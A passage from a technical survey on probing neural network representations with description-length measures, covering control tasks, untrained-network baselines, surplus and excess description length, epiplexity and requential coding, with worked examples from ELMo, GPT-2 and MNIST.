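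These figures also give a better baseline for the compression ratio than the uniform code. On layer 1, the online compression ratio is 9.89 for the random tags and 53.06 for the real tags. The random tags contain no linguistic information, but words recur, and once the probe has learned a word's tag, later occurrences take few bits to encode. A ratio of 10 on a real word-level task could therefore come entirely from memorised words.

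Part of the control codelength doesn't depend on the probe. Bob has no information about a word's random tag until Alice sends it, and sending it takes an average of $H$ bits, the entropy of the tag frequencies. For example, with 40,000 distinct words and an $H$ of 4 bits, no code could average less than 160,000 bits. Real tags have no such minimum, because words with similar grammar tend to have similar vectors, and a probe can often predict the tag of a word it wasn't trained on.

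The control codelength also depends on how easily the probe can identify the word. It rises from 302,000 bits on layer 0 to 717,000 on layer 2, probably because the deeper layers mix in more context and make the word harder to recognise. This makes it harder to use the difference between the control and real codelengths as a score. The difference is 419,000 bits on layer 1 and 602,000 on layer 2, so layer 2 would score higher even though its real tags take more bits to encode. Hewitt and Liang found the same conflict when they measured accuracy. Their linear probe was more accurate on layer 1 (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on layer 2 (31.4 against 26.0). They suggested that the probe might be more accurate on layer 1 because word identity is easier to read there.

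Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) presented a way to test this suggestion in *Conditional probing*. Suppose a representation contained only the tags that the word itself doesn't determine. An ordinary probe would score worse on it than on plain word embeddings, since most words are unambiguous, and the researcher would miss what the representation adds. To avoid this, they train one probe on the embedding joined to the representation and another on the embedding joined to a vector of zeros, then subtract the second result from the first. A representation can then score well without repeating information that is already in the embedding.

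Simply subtracting the embeddings' score gave ELMo's first layer 0.20 bits of usable information about coarse tags beyond the embeddings, and its second layer 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Layer 1 stayed ahead, but its lead halved, so Hewitt and Liang's suggestion was partly right. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer model from 2019, tag information missing from the embeddings also lasted into deeper layers than earlier probes had suggested. Hewitt and colleagues note that conditional probing could be combined with MDL probing, which would mean subtracting codelengths instead of losses. For comparing layers, this seems better than subtracting a control codelength, because it removes the contribution of word identity without giving a layer a better score for making word identity harder to extract.

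### Untrained networks

A control task changes the labels and keeps the network, but one can also keep the labels and use an untrained network as the baseline. For seven tasks, Voita and Titov compared the codelengths of trained ELMo with those of a copy in which they had randomised the layers above the embeddings. The table gives online codelengths in thousands of bits.

| Task | Embeddings | Untrained layer 1 | Trained layer 1 |
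|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tags | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Phrase types | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Dependency labels | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Named entities | 40 | 35 | 27 |
| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Coreference | 60 | 65 | 51 |
| Relations between two nouns | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 |

The trained layer gives the shortest code on every task, but the untrained layer's code is often much shorter than the embeddings' code. On part-of-speech tagging, the trained layer saves 270,000 bits over the embeddings, and the untrained layer saves 168,000, or 62% as much. Random recurrent layers blend each word's vector with those of its neighbours, and neighbouring words are good evidence for a tag. The untrained layer provides only 9% of the trained layer's saving on semantic roles and 12% on phrase types. Without this baseline, one would attribute to ELMo's training a large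 saving on tagging that comes from the architecture and the embeddings.

Coreference is the exception, because on the second layer only the online code favours the trained network. Voita and Titov also write that random contextual layers are better than the embeddings alone, but on coreference the random layers are about 5,000 bits worse under the online code.

An untrained network is a useful baseline because it preserves much of the input, but this also means that a probe can score well on it for a different reason than on the trained network. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained recurrent network on the same embeddings. The linear probe's accuracy was almost equal, at 96.6% for ELMo and 96.3% for the untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4 for ELMo and 20.6 for the untrained network. The probe could identify words more easily in the untrained network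 and probably relied on their identities more, so the similar accuracies don't show that training the second layer added nothing.

For some tasks, an untrained network is also the only practical baseline. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) probed seven language models on six languages. They built a control task for part-of-speech tags, and selectivity was positive on every layer for every language except Igbo, which is poorly represented in the models' training data. They couldn't build one for news topics, because an article has no word type that can be given a random label. Named entities were also difficult because a name can span several words, so for both tasks they compared the models with untrained networks instead. On Luganda news topics, some layers of the trained models scored below the untrained baseline, and Aduah and Meyer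 could not explain why.

### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues object that a control task doesn't resemble language, because it gives each word a single tag, while real words are often ambiguous. The best possible solution to the control task is therefore a lookup table that returns the tag seen in training, or the most frequent tag if the word is new. Such a table has no learned parameters in the usual sense. A criterion that favours probes unable to reproduce it is favouring probes that are bad at memorising.

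This is a serious problem for selectivity as a rule for choosing probes, but less so for codelengths, which include the bits needed for memorisation. The lookup table may have no trained weights, but its entries are labels that Alice had to send. A probe can still memorise a few irregular words if doing so shortens the total code.

They also dispute what the probes' errors show. Hewitt and Liang noticed that the multilayer probe often tagged singular names ending in "s", such as "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural, a mistake the linear probe made less often. They suspected that the larger probe was combining two features, being a name and looking plural, in a way that misrepresents what ELMo encodes. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe makes fewer errors overall, so choosing the more selective probe increases the risk of misreading the representation. The overall error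 rates support this reply, but they don't show whether a distinction comes from ELMo or from the probe, which was Hewitt and Liang's concern.

A further objection comes from an experiment in which two baselines give conflicting results. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, used no separate probe. To find a word's tag, they gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, an input made up of 200 trainable vectors, the sentence and then the word, and read the tag from the model's prediction of the next token. They trained only the 200 vectors.

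Prompting reached 94.28% accuracy on real tags, slightly more than a multilayer probe, but also 74.48% on random ones. Its selectivity was therefore the worst of the three methods, at 19.8 against 24.4 for the multilayer probe and 40.8 for a linear one. On an untrained GPT-2, prompting looked best because it reached only 13.1% on real tags, barely more than the 12.6% from always guessing the most frequent tag, while the multilayer probe reached 47.9%. Accuracy on random tags also fell for all three methods when GPT-2 was untrained, to 7.7% for prompting. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe, contrary to the assumption behind control tasks.

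They are right about this, and ELMo's control codelengths support the same conclusion. But the untrained network isn't a neutral test of prompting either, because the trainable vectors work by steering GPT-2's own layers, and randomising those layers disables the probe along with the representation. Li and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. The vectors can't learn the task without a trained network, but with one they can memorise a great many arbitrary tags, as the 74.48% shows.

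Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, asked what a control task measures in terms of information. Write $Y$ for the real tag, $C$ for the control tag and $R$ for the representation. If one uses loss instead of accuracy, the control loss minus the real loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_C - \mathcal{L}_Y = \big[H(C \mid R) - H(Y \mid R)\big] + \big[\mathrm{KL}_C - \mathrm{KL}_Y\big],$$

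where each KL term is the probe's own error on that task. Zhu and Rudzicz assume that the control tags are independent of the representation. In that case $H(C \mid R)$ is a constant, and the difference equals the mutual information $I(Y;R)$ plus a constant and the gap between the two errors. They show that a baseline proposed by Pimentel and colleagues has nearly the same error. It keeps the real labels and replaces each representation with a vector that depends only on the word.

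The assumption would be correct if every occurrence of a word got a fresh random tag. But in Hewitt and Liang's design the tag is a function of the word, and the representation largely identifies the word. If the tag and the representation were independent, no probe could beat guessing from the tag frequencies, yet the multilayer probes were right more than 90% of the time. When the representation identifies the word exactly, $H(C \mid R)$ is zero and the whole control loss is $\mathrm{KL}_C$, the probe's error. The control then measures how well the probe has learned a lookup table from this representation, and the difference is not an estimate of mutual information.

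Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments also support the equivalence less than their summary suggests. They trained probes with more than 10,000 settings in English, French and Spanish and ranked them by both criteria. The rank correlation was between 0.09 and 0.16, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They call this high agreement because accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion correlated just as weakly. A safer conclusion is that no two of these criteria reliably pick the same probe.

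None of these baselines shows that a network uses the information a probe finds. *Before the Choice* (2026), a framework for studying how language models represent future choices, treats use as a separate question and cites earlier work that found high probing accuracy for properties a model didn't need for its task. Testing for use requires an intervention, such as removing the information and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

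### Designing a control for current models

Researchers still use selectivity, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents it as a baseline for probing accuracy. But many of the labels they now study are unrelated to word types, so the control has to target a different shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) provides an example.

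They studied the reasoning that two open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, write before answering a question. At each token of this reasoning, they copied the model's hidden state into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" otherwise. A linear probe predicted this label from the state alone. They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random recovering state above a random failed one, where 0.5 is chance. Over 25 tasks, the average AUROC was 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen.

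The obvious shortcut is position. States from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by working out how far along a state is. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for this:

- The origin control gives all states at the same position one fixed random label, with the overall share of recovering states unchanged. A probe can predict these labels only by recovering the position and memorising its label.
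- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. Every position keeps its true success rate, but which states succeed there is random. A probe can use only the success rates.

The control probes scored 0.62 for LLaMA and 0.60 for Qwen on the origin control, and 0.55 for LLaMA and 0.53 for Qwen on the within-position control. Position therefore explains some of the result but not most of it. Selectivity against the within-position control was positive for both models on all 25 tasks, but for Qwen it was only 0.04 on one task, where its real probe was also close to chance.

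To test for other shortcuts, one makes labels that preserve the shortcut and destroy everything else, then trains the same probe on them with the same settings. Mehrafarin and Konstas reused the regularisation strength chosen for the real probe. They also kept all states from each question in the same fold of the data, so the probe couldn't succeed by having trained on other states from the same question.

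Question difficulty may give the probe another shortcut. Easy questions could have more recovering states than hard ones, and a hidden state could reveal how easy its question is. Shuffling labels across questions breaks this link, so question difficulty would raise the selectivity score as if it were real information about the state. Shuffling labels within each question would preserve that question's success rate and show how much difficulty alone explains.

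In an MDL study, one would compute a codelength instead of an AUROC for each set of control labels, and the two designs would measure different things. Origin labels are a fixed function of position, so a probe that can read the position could eventually predict them perfectly. Their codelength therefore mainly reflects the bits needed to learn an arbitrary map. Within-position labels cannot be predicted better than the success rates allow, so most of their codelength comes from the data part of the code. Comparing them with the real labels shows how many bits the state saves beyond position, but reveals little about how complicated the real map is.

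### Baselines for a map between two networks

The same distinction matters when the target is a second network's representation. Suppose a researcher gives networks A and B the same sentences and trains a map from A's vector for each word to B's vector for the same word. Vectors need a different code from tags, but the researcher can build the baselines in much the same way.

The simplest control is a shuffled pairing, which matches each of A's vectors with B's vector for a randomly chosen word in the data. This leaves both sets of vectors unchanged but removes the correspondence between them. A map trained on these pairs can still learn general properties of B's vectors, such as their mean and spread, but A's vectors no longer help to predict B's. The control therefore tests whether a short code comes entirely from regularities within B. For example, if B's vectors all lie close to their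 average, even a map that ignores A will have small errors.

A full shuffle is a weak baseline, because the real pairs will have a shorter code whenever both networks encode which word they have read. A stricter control, like the within-position one, shuffles B's vectors only among occurrences of the same word. The map can then still learn B's average vector for each word. If the real pairs have a shorter code than these shuffled pairs, A also carries information about how B represents the word's context.

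An untrained source network is a baseline for the effect of A's training. The researcher keeps the sentences, the correct pairing and A's architecture, but resets A's weights. The untrained network still passes on much of the input, and a flexible map can use that information to reconstruct part of what B computes. If the code is no shorter with the trained A than with the untrained one, there is no evidence that training brought A closer to B, however accurate the map is.

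The following codelengths are invented.

| Pairs used to train the map | Codelength of B's vectors (thousand bits) |
|---|---|
| Fully shuffled | 1,000 |
| Shuffled among occurrences of the same word | 550 |
| Correct pairs, untrained A | 480 |
| Correct pairs, trained A | 400 |

The trained network saves 600,000 bits compared with the full shuffle. Word identity alone is enough to save 450,000 of those bits, and the untrained network saves 520,000, so only 80,000 depend on A's training. These amounts are approximate because each codelength also includes the bits needed to learn a map, and the map differs in each case.

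Shuffled pairs can show that A and B are related, but not whether the map between them is simple, because random pairing leaves almost nothing to learn and nearly all the bits are in the data part. Judging simplicity requires a control that a map can learn by memorising, like Hewitt and Liang's. One option is to give each word in A the average B vector of another word, chosen at random once and kept for every occurrence. The model part for these pairs measures how many bits an arbitrary dictionary between the two networks would need. A real map with a similar model part would be no simpler than such a dictionary, even if it were accurate.

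Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained embeddings in their untrained baseline, so it isolates what the layers above had learned. Resetting the embeddings as well would test the whole network and would probably make the baseline easier to beat. One should also rescale the untrained vectors to match the scale of the trained ones, since a probe may learn slowly from very small inputs, and repeat the reset with several random seeds. Resetting B instead of A would instead measure how well the map can fit a target that no training has shaped, and a flexible enough map may fit even such a target.

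## Separating the cost of the map from noise in the labels

When labels are noisy, the codelength keeps growing after the probe has learned everything it can. Suppose an annotator mislabels one word in ten at random. No probe can predict these mistakes, so Alice has to keep using bits to send them. The same happens when the labels are correct but the representation doesn't determine them, as with a context-free embedding of "love". In both cases, an average of $H(Y \mid R)$ bits of uncertainty remains per label, so the expected codelength for $n$ labels is at least $n H(Y \mid R)$ bits.

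This minimum grows without limit as $n$ increases, even though the map stays the same. In the earlier 1,024-label example, sending another million labels at 0.15 bits each would add 150,000 bits to both totals, and the 253-bit difference between the two maps would be less than 0.2% of either total. Whitney and colleagues therefore argue that a codelength describes a dataset of a particular size. To describe a map, they fix a target loss for the probe and measure what the probe needs to reach it.

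### When more data reverses the ranking

They start from the loss-data curve, which plots a probe's average loss on new examples, $L(n)$, against the number $n$ of training examples. Conventional scores and codelengths use only the part of the curve up to the size of the dataset. If the curves of two representations cross, the ranking can depend on that size.

Whitney and colleagues construct an example with two representations. Each input $x$ is a string of $d$ random bits. A hidden string $s$ picks out some of the positions, and the label is 1 if $x$ has an odd number of ones in those positions and 0 otherwise. The first representation is the label itself, flipped with probability $\alpha$. The second is the raw input $x$.

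A probe given the noisy label can do no better than repeat it, which is correct with probability $1-\alpha$ at any $n$. With the raw input, each labelled example gives one linear equation about $s$. After training on $d$ linearly independent inputs, the probe can solve for $s$ and make no more mistakes.

Suppose $d = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, and an ideal learner knows the noise rate and can solve the equations. Given the noisy label, each label takes 0.469 bits to encode. Given the raw input, a label takes one bit if its input is linearly independent of the earlier inputs, and no bits otherwise.

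| Labels sent | Noisy label: total bits | Raw input: total bits | Raw input: loss on the next label (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23 | 50 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 47 | 99 | 0.39 |
| 200 | 94 | 100 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 469 | 100 | 0.00 |

The raw input has the lower loss from about 100 labels, but its codelength becomes shorter only after 213, because the total includes the many bits needed to encode the early labels. The crossing point also depends on the learner. Neural networks trained by gradient descent are known to be bad at learning parities, so an ordinary probe would need far more examples.

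### Surplus description length

Whitney and colleagues choose a loss threshold $\varepsilon$ and count only the loss above it:

$$\mathrm{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \big[L(i) - \varepsilon\big]_+,$$

where $[c]_+$ is $c$ if $c$ is positive and 0 otherwise. This is the surplus description length, the area between the curve and a horizontal line at $\varepsilon$. If the loss never rises again after reaching $\varepsilon$, further data adds nothing to the sum.

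They also define a simpler measure, the $\varepsilon$ sample complexity, which is the smallest $n$ for which $L(n) \le \varepsilon$. It doesn't require log loss, so a researcher could, for example, count the examples a probe needs to reach 95% accuracy.

In the parity example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ bits, the raw input has a surplus of about 90 bits and a sample complexity of 103. The noisy label has an infinite surplus because its loss stays at 0.469 bits. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ bits, the noisy label's surplus is zero and the raw input's is about 50 bits. The ranking still depends on the choice of $\varepsilon$, but the researcher now has to state how good the map must be.

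For research benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw inputs with all the available labels and using its validation loss as $\varepsilon$. Apart from sampling error, this loss can't be below the noise level $H(Y \mid X)$, because a model has reached it. Any representation at least as useful as the raw inputs can reach it too. In an application, $\varepsilon$ should come from the requirements. If an object detector only has to be right in 80% of video frames, the best representation is the one that reaches 80% with the fewest labels.

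If $\varepsilon$ is set below the noise level, the surplus is infinite for every probe. If $\varepsilon$ is exactly at the noise level, the surplus is bounded only if the loss approaches that level quickly enough, although Whitney and colleagues describe it as bounded. For example, in the standard result for a probe with $d$ identifiable parameters, the extra $\frac{d}{2}\log_2 n$ bits grow slowly but without limit. The threshold should therefore be somewhat above the best loss that seems achievable.

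### Surplus for ELMo and for handwritten digits

Whitney and colleagues tested these measures on ELMo in 2020, using Voita and Titov's part-of-speech probe. The codelengths and surpluses below are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), and the threshold is 0.1 nats per label.

| Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codelength, 461 labels | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| Surplus, 461 labels | > 479 | > 529 | > 562 |
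| Codelength, 474,838 labels | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| Surplus, 474,838 labels | > 40,883 | 2,765 | 7,070 |
| Sample complexity | > 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

Layer 0, the context-free embedding, has the shortest code with 461 labels, but layer 1 has the shortest by a wide margin with 474,838. This is probably because a probe can quickly learn the usual tags of common words from the embedding but can't resolve the ambiguous ones. The embedding probe's loss was still 0.17 nats at the end. With 461 labels, no layer has reached the threshold, so the surplus has only lower bounds and can't yet be used to rank the layers.

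The surplus is sensitive to $\varepsilon$ when the loss curve is nearly flat. Lowering $\varepsilon$ by a small amount adds at least that amount for every training size at which the loss was above the old threshold, and the sample complexity is the number of these sizes. For layer 1, lowering $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.09 would add at least 2,380 nats and nearly double the reported surplus. Reporting the surplus at several thresholds is therefore worthwhile.

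The reported values also don't quite fit the definition. Since $[L(i)-\varepsilon]_+$ is at least $L(i)-\varepsilon$, the surplus must be at least the codelength minus $n\varepsilon$. For layer 1 this minimum is about 5,165 nats, but the reported surplus is 2,765. The curve was measured at only ten dataset sizes, with finer measurements added later near the threshold, which may explain the mismatch. The minimums for the three layers are in the same order as the reported values, so the ranking seems reliable even if the exact figures are wrong.

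The same reversal occurred on MNIST. With 60 labels, the shortest code came from an autoencoder, a network that had learned to compress each digit into eight numbers. With 31,936 labels, the shortest came from the features of a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, at 2,165 nats, compared with 4,898 for the autoencoder and 5,002 for raw pixels. With that many labels, the pixels had a lower loss than the autoencoder (0.10 against 0.13) but still had a longer codelength, as in the parity example.

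### Excess description length

Surplus requires a threshold and enough data to reach it. Donoway, Joren, Roger and Leike proposed an alternative that requires neither in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. The excess description length is

$$\mathrm{EDL} = L^{\text{online}} - n\,L_{\text{test}},$$

where $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final model's average loss on held-out examples. This is the model part of an online code, with the final loss measured on new labels and not on the training labels.

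The choice between subtracting the training loss and the test loss matters when labels are noisy. Suppose an annotator flips 10% of the binary labels, and a large probe memorises its training set. Its training loss is close to zero, so subtracting that would leave all the noise, at least 0.469 bits per label, in the model part of the codelength. The test loss includes the noise, so subtracting it removes the noise.

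Let $L^*$ be the lowest loss that any setting of the probe's weights could reach on new data. If one measures surplus over $n$ labels relative to $L^*$, then

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \mathrm{SDL}_n - n\,(L_{\text{test}} - L^*).$$

The excess is therefore never larger than this surplus, and the two are equal if the final probe is as good as possible. Otherwise, the excess leaves out what the probe has yet to learn. Donoway and colleagues prove that the difference per label vanishes if the test loss approaches $L^*$ as data increases. The difference between the totals may not vanish, because it is the difference per label multiplied by $n$.

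They also prove that the excess is non-negative on average if no training step is expected to raise the loss on new data. Small gradient steps and stopping before the probe overfits usually meet this condition. Large learning rates and training for too long can break it. The memorising probe above would probably have a test loss well over 0.469 bits, and subtracting that loss could make its excess negative. A single measurement can also be slightly negative by chance.

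The test set needs to be large, because any error in its average loss gets multiplied by $n$. For example, if the loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 bits across examples, a test set of 10,000 examples gives the average to within about 0.005 bits. With a million training labels, that is an uncertainty of about 5,000 bits in the excess.

A small excess can mean that the map is easy or that the probe has barely started learning it. In the parity example, encoding the first 50 labels from the raw input takes 50 bits, but the probe still can't predict the next one, so its test loss is one bit and the excess is zero. After 1,000 labels the excess is 100 bits, which is the length of $s$. The noisy label's excess is correctly zero at every $n$, because the probe has nothing to learn. At 50 labels the two representations therefore have the same excess, even though the map from the raw input takes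 100 more bits to learn.

### Random labels that recur

If each example gets its own random label from $k$ equally likely ones, the online code takes about $n\log_2 k$ bits. The test loss is $\log_2 k$ bits per label, so the excess is zero. A probe may memorise the training labels, but this doesn't help it predict the test labels, which are independent of them.

In Hewitt and Liang's control task, each word has the same random tag in the training and test sets, so memorising the tags also helps a probe on the test set. The map is arbitrary, but it generalises to new occurrences of the same words, so it adds to the excess.

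Donoway and colleagues analyse a simple model that fits this case. There are $K$ equally common concepts, here the distinct words. A label takes $\Delta$ more bits if its concept is new than if the probe has seen it before, and one example is enough to learn a concept. With $u = n/K$, the expected excess is approximately

$$K\Delta\,\big[1 - (1+u)e^{-u}\big].$$

For 40,000 words and 4 bits per tag, this gives about 750 bits after 4,000 labels, 42,000 after 40,000 labels and nearly 160,000, the length of the complete list of tags, after 400,000. The excess is small at first because most test words are still unknown. In real text, rare words would take much longer to appear, so the excess would grow more slowly.

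Donoway and colleagues are right that a substantially positive excess shows that the data has learnable structure, but that structure can be a list of arbitrary facts. Showing that a map is simpler than such a list requires comparing the map's excess with that of a control task at a similar test loss.

Another model involves a rule that applies to only some inputs. If a rule saves one bit on 1% of inputs, learning it lowers the average loss by only 0.01 bits, so these measures barely distinguish bridges that differ only in rare cases. If $\varepsilon$ is more than 0.01 bits above the final loss, the surplus could leave out such a rule altogether.

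The paper also considers how much information one label can give about the rule. Suppose a learner gives equal weight to 1,024 possible rules, and a binary label rules out all but one. The learner gains 10 bits about the rule. It had given this label a probability of 1/1,024, so the label also takes 10 bits to encode. Averaged over both possible labels, however, a binary label can't provide more than one bit, because its mutual information with the rule can't exceed the entropy of either. This contradicts the paper's suggestion that the mutual information can be higher.

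If a language model has to begin each reply with "The answer is", its early progress may come mostly from learning this format, which can obscure how well it is learning the answers. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

### What fine-tuning experiments found

*Bits That Count*, the empirical companion to this theory, appeared at ICML in 2026. It applies excess description length to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model on a new task. Fine-tuning can elicit an ability the model already has or teach it a new one. The study found that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching for comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to elicit a large part of a model's best performance. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning.

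The theory paper previews some of the measurements, made on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, the excess fell to nearly zero. Teaching a model beforehand a skill that the task depended on, such as multiplication, reduced the information it needed for the task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

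The pre-teaching experiment is the most relevant one for probing, because it changed what the model had already learned and the measured excess fell. If the excess had depended only on the labels, it would have stayed the same. A better representation should likewise reduce the excess for a probe. But fine-tuning changes the language model itself, whereas a probe leaves it frozen, so the effects may differ in size with a probe.

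Donoway and colleagues also used the excess to predict when LoRA would fall behind full fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. It began to fall behind at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of excess per trainable weight for elicited abilities, but only above about 1 bit for taught ones. They say these thresholds have no theoretical explanation yet.

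### Epiplexity

Excess and surplus both measure what a learner absorbs during training. Finzi and colleagues start from the model itself. Among all programs $P$ that run within a time limit $T$, they take the one that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right],$$

where $|P|$ is the program's length in bits and $X$ is the whole dataset. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, and the second term is its time-bounded entropy. A conditional version, which suits probing, gives the program the inputs and asks it to predict only the labels.

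A pattern counts as structure if including it in the program saves more bits than describing it takes, and the program can use it within the time limit. Everything else counts as randomness. The division also depends on the amount of data, because a detail that isn't worth storing for a thousand labels may be worth storing for a million. Epiplexity therefore typically grows with the dataset, though usually much more slowly than the entropy.

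Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, after 48 updates by a fixed rule. At each update, the rule sets every cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Under rule 15, the loss fell quickly to its minimum, so the data had little epiplexity and little entropy. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, so the data had high epiplexity. Under rule 30, the models made no progress, so the data had nearly the maximum entropy and no measurable epiplexity.

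All three rules are deterministic, and each can be written in eight bits. Rule 30 was nevertheless indistinguishable from noise for these models, so its excess would be close to zero, as it is for random labels. Subtracting the final loss therefore removes everything the probe failed to learn, whether that is true noise or a deterministic map that was too hard for it. A low model part together with a high final loss doesn't show that a map is simple.

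The direction of prediction can also matter. When Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games, putting the final board before the moves produced more epiplexity and more entropy than putting it after them. Working out the moves from the final board takes more knowledge of the game than working out the board from the moves, which is routine.

### Requential coding

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss, which is almost the same as the excess description length. They acknowledge that the justification for this estimate is incomplete, because the estimate subtracts one upper bound from another and so need not be an upper bound on anything. Their argument also shows only that a short program for the trained model exists, not that it would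 run within the time limit.

Requential coding avoids both problems by sending a model without sending the real data. Alice trains a teacher model on the real data and saves copies along the way. She and Bob start with identical copies of an untrained student model. At each step, one of the saved teachers generates a synthetic example, Alice sends it to Bob, and both train their students on it. Bob ends up with the same student as Alice without ever seeing the real labels.

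Alice can send any typical example from the teacher, so she can use a code that doesn't encode the randomness in choosing one. Sending an example takes about $\mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher} \,\|\, \text{student})$ bits, plus a small overhead. If the student's predictions already match the teacher's, only the overhead remains, however noisy the labels are.

Finzi and colleagues found that the simpler estimate is typically several times larger than the requential one. It is roughly what requential coding would give if the teacher were always the finished model. An early student is far from the finished model, so each step takes many bits, whereas a teacher that stays slightly ahead of the student takes fewer. For a binary label, suppose the student gives one answer a probability of 0.5. A finished model that gives it 0.9 is 0.53 bits away, but an intermediate teacher that gives it 0.6 is only 0.03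 bits away.

Requential coding adds an overhead of $\log_2(1+\mathrm{KL}) + 4$ bits per transmission. This is negligible for the large batches of text in the experiments, but it is at least four bits, and a binary label takes only one bit to send without a probe. Using requential coding for a probe would therefore require sending labels together in large batches.

Requential coding usually takes 2 to 10 times as long as the simpler estimate, because the teacher has to generate the training examples. A probe that outputs one label at a time might be near the lower end, since the slowdown is smaller for short sequences. The two estimates ranked datasets similarly in most of the experiments, especially datasets of the same kind, but similar rankings aren't guaranteed. Finzi and colleagues recommend the simpler estimate for rough rankings and requential coding when accuracy matters.

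### Which quantity to report

The surplus at a stated $\varepsilon$ seems best for comparing maps, because every probe has to reach the same loss. With the excess, each probe can stop at a different loss, so a representation can score well by supporting only a crude map. The total codelength is still the right measure of how many bits it takes to send a particular set of labels.

If there is too little data to reach a useful threshold, the excess is a reasonable substitute, as long as the researcher also reports $n$ and the final test loss. Two excesses are comparable only if their test losses are similar. If the absolute number of bits matters, as when comparing a learned map with a written formula, an estimate that may be several times too large isn't good enough. Requential coding is worth the extra computation in that case, although it still gives only an upper bound on the shortest description.

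If the probe hasn't reached $\varepsilon$ with all the available data, the measured surplus is only a lower bound. Whitney and colleagues' algorithm is stricter and treats an estimate as complete only if the measured loss is at most $\varepsilon/2$, to allow for sampling error. By this rule, their surpluses for ELMo's layers 1 and 2 would also be lower bounds, since $\varepsilon$ was 0.1 and the final losses of 0.08 and 0.09 were above 0.05. Repeating the measurement with more random subsets would show whether the loss is reliably below $\varepsilon$.

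A lower bound is still enough for some comparisons. ELMo's layer 0 has a surplus above 40,883 nats and layer 1 has a surplus of 2,765, so layer 0's map is more complex. On MNIST, the pixels have a surplus of 1,837 nats and the autoencoder has one above 1,705, so either map could be the simpler one. If both surpluses are known only as lower bounds, they can't be ranked. More data may turn a lower bound into an exact value, but if the representation lacks the necessary information, the surplus is infinite. A curve that has levelled off above $\varepsilon$ suggests this, though a map the probe can't learn, such as rule 30, would produce the same curve.

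## How the result depends on the probe family, the prior and the wording of the target

Whether a map is too hard to learn depends on the learner. Finzi and colleagues' language models could not distinguish the output of Rule 30 from noise, but anyone who knows the rule can compute every cell. A description length always depends on the language used to write the description. For a probe, that language consists of the architecture, the prior, the training procedure, and the way the researcher scales the inputs and codes the labels.

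### The constant in Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity $K_U(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ on a computer $U$. The computer has to be universal, meaning that it can imitate any other. The invariance theorem, on which Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, build their own results, limits how much the choice of computer matters. For any two universal computers $U$ and $W$,

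$$|K_U(x) - K_W(x)| \le c_{UW} \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The constant is roughly the length of an interpreter, a program that lets one computer run the other's programs. It doesn't depend on $x$, so it becomes negligible for objects with very long descriptions.

For two particular maps, however, the constant can decide the ranking. Suppose map A takes 1,000 bits on $U$ and map B takes 5,000. Another computer, $W$, prints B whenever a program starts with 0, and runs the rest of the program on $U$ when it starts with 1. $W$ is still universal, but on it B takes 1 bit and A takes 1,001. The theorem still holds because an interpreter for $W$ has to contain B, which makes the constant about 5,000 bits, more than the original difference of 4,000.

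The theorem allows $W$, although nobody would choose it in good faith. Shaw and colleagues accept that such a constant becomes negligible only as datasets grow more complex, and they don't say how large it is. Since each of the two lengths can shift by up to $c_{UW}$, the ranking is certain to stay the same after a change of computer only if the lengths differ by more than $2c_{UW}$.

### The same problem in a probe

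A researcher could make map B's codelength equally short by giving the probe a ready-made layer that computes the map. More ordinary choices can still change the codelength by thousands of bits.

The prior over the weights is one such choice. In a linear probe, the singular values of the weight matrix measure how strongly the probe responds along separate directions. Suppose one matrix has a single singular value of 2 and another has four singular values of 1. A normal prior penalizes the sum of the squares, which is 4 for both. A prior based on the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values, can instead penalize the square of that sum, which is 4 for the first matrix and 16 for the second. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) use a prior of this second kind to show how description length depends on the prior, and they warn that one can always "hack" the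 prior to favour certain probes. They also treat the two priors as the same distribution, but the penalties agree only for matrices with a single nonzero singular value.

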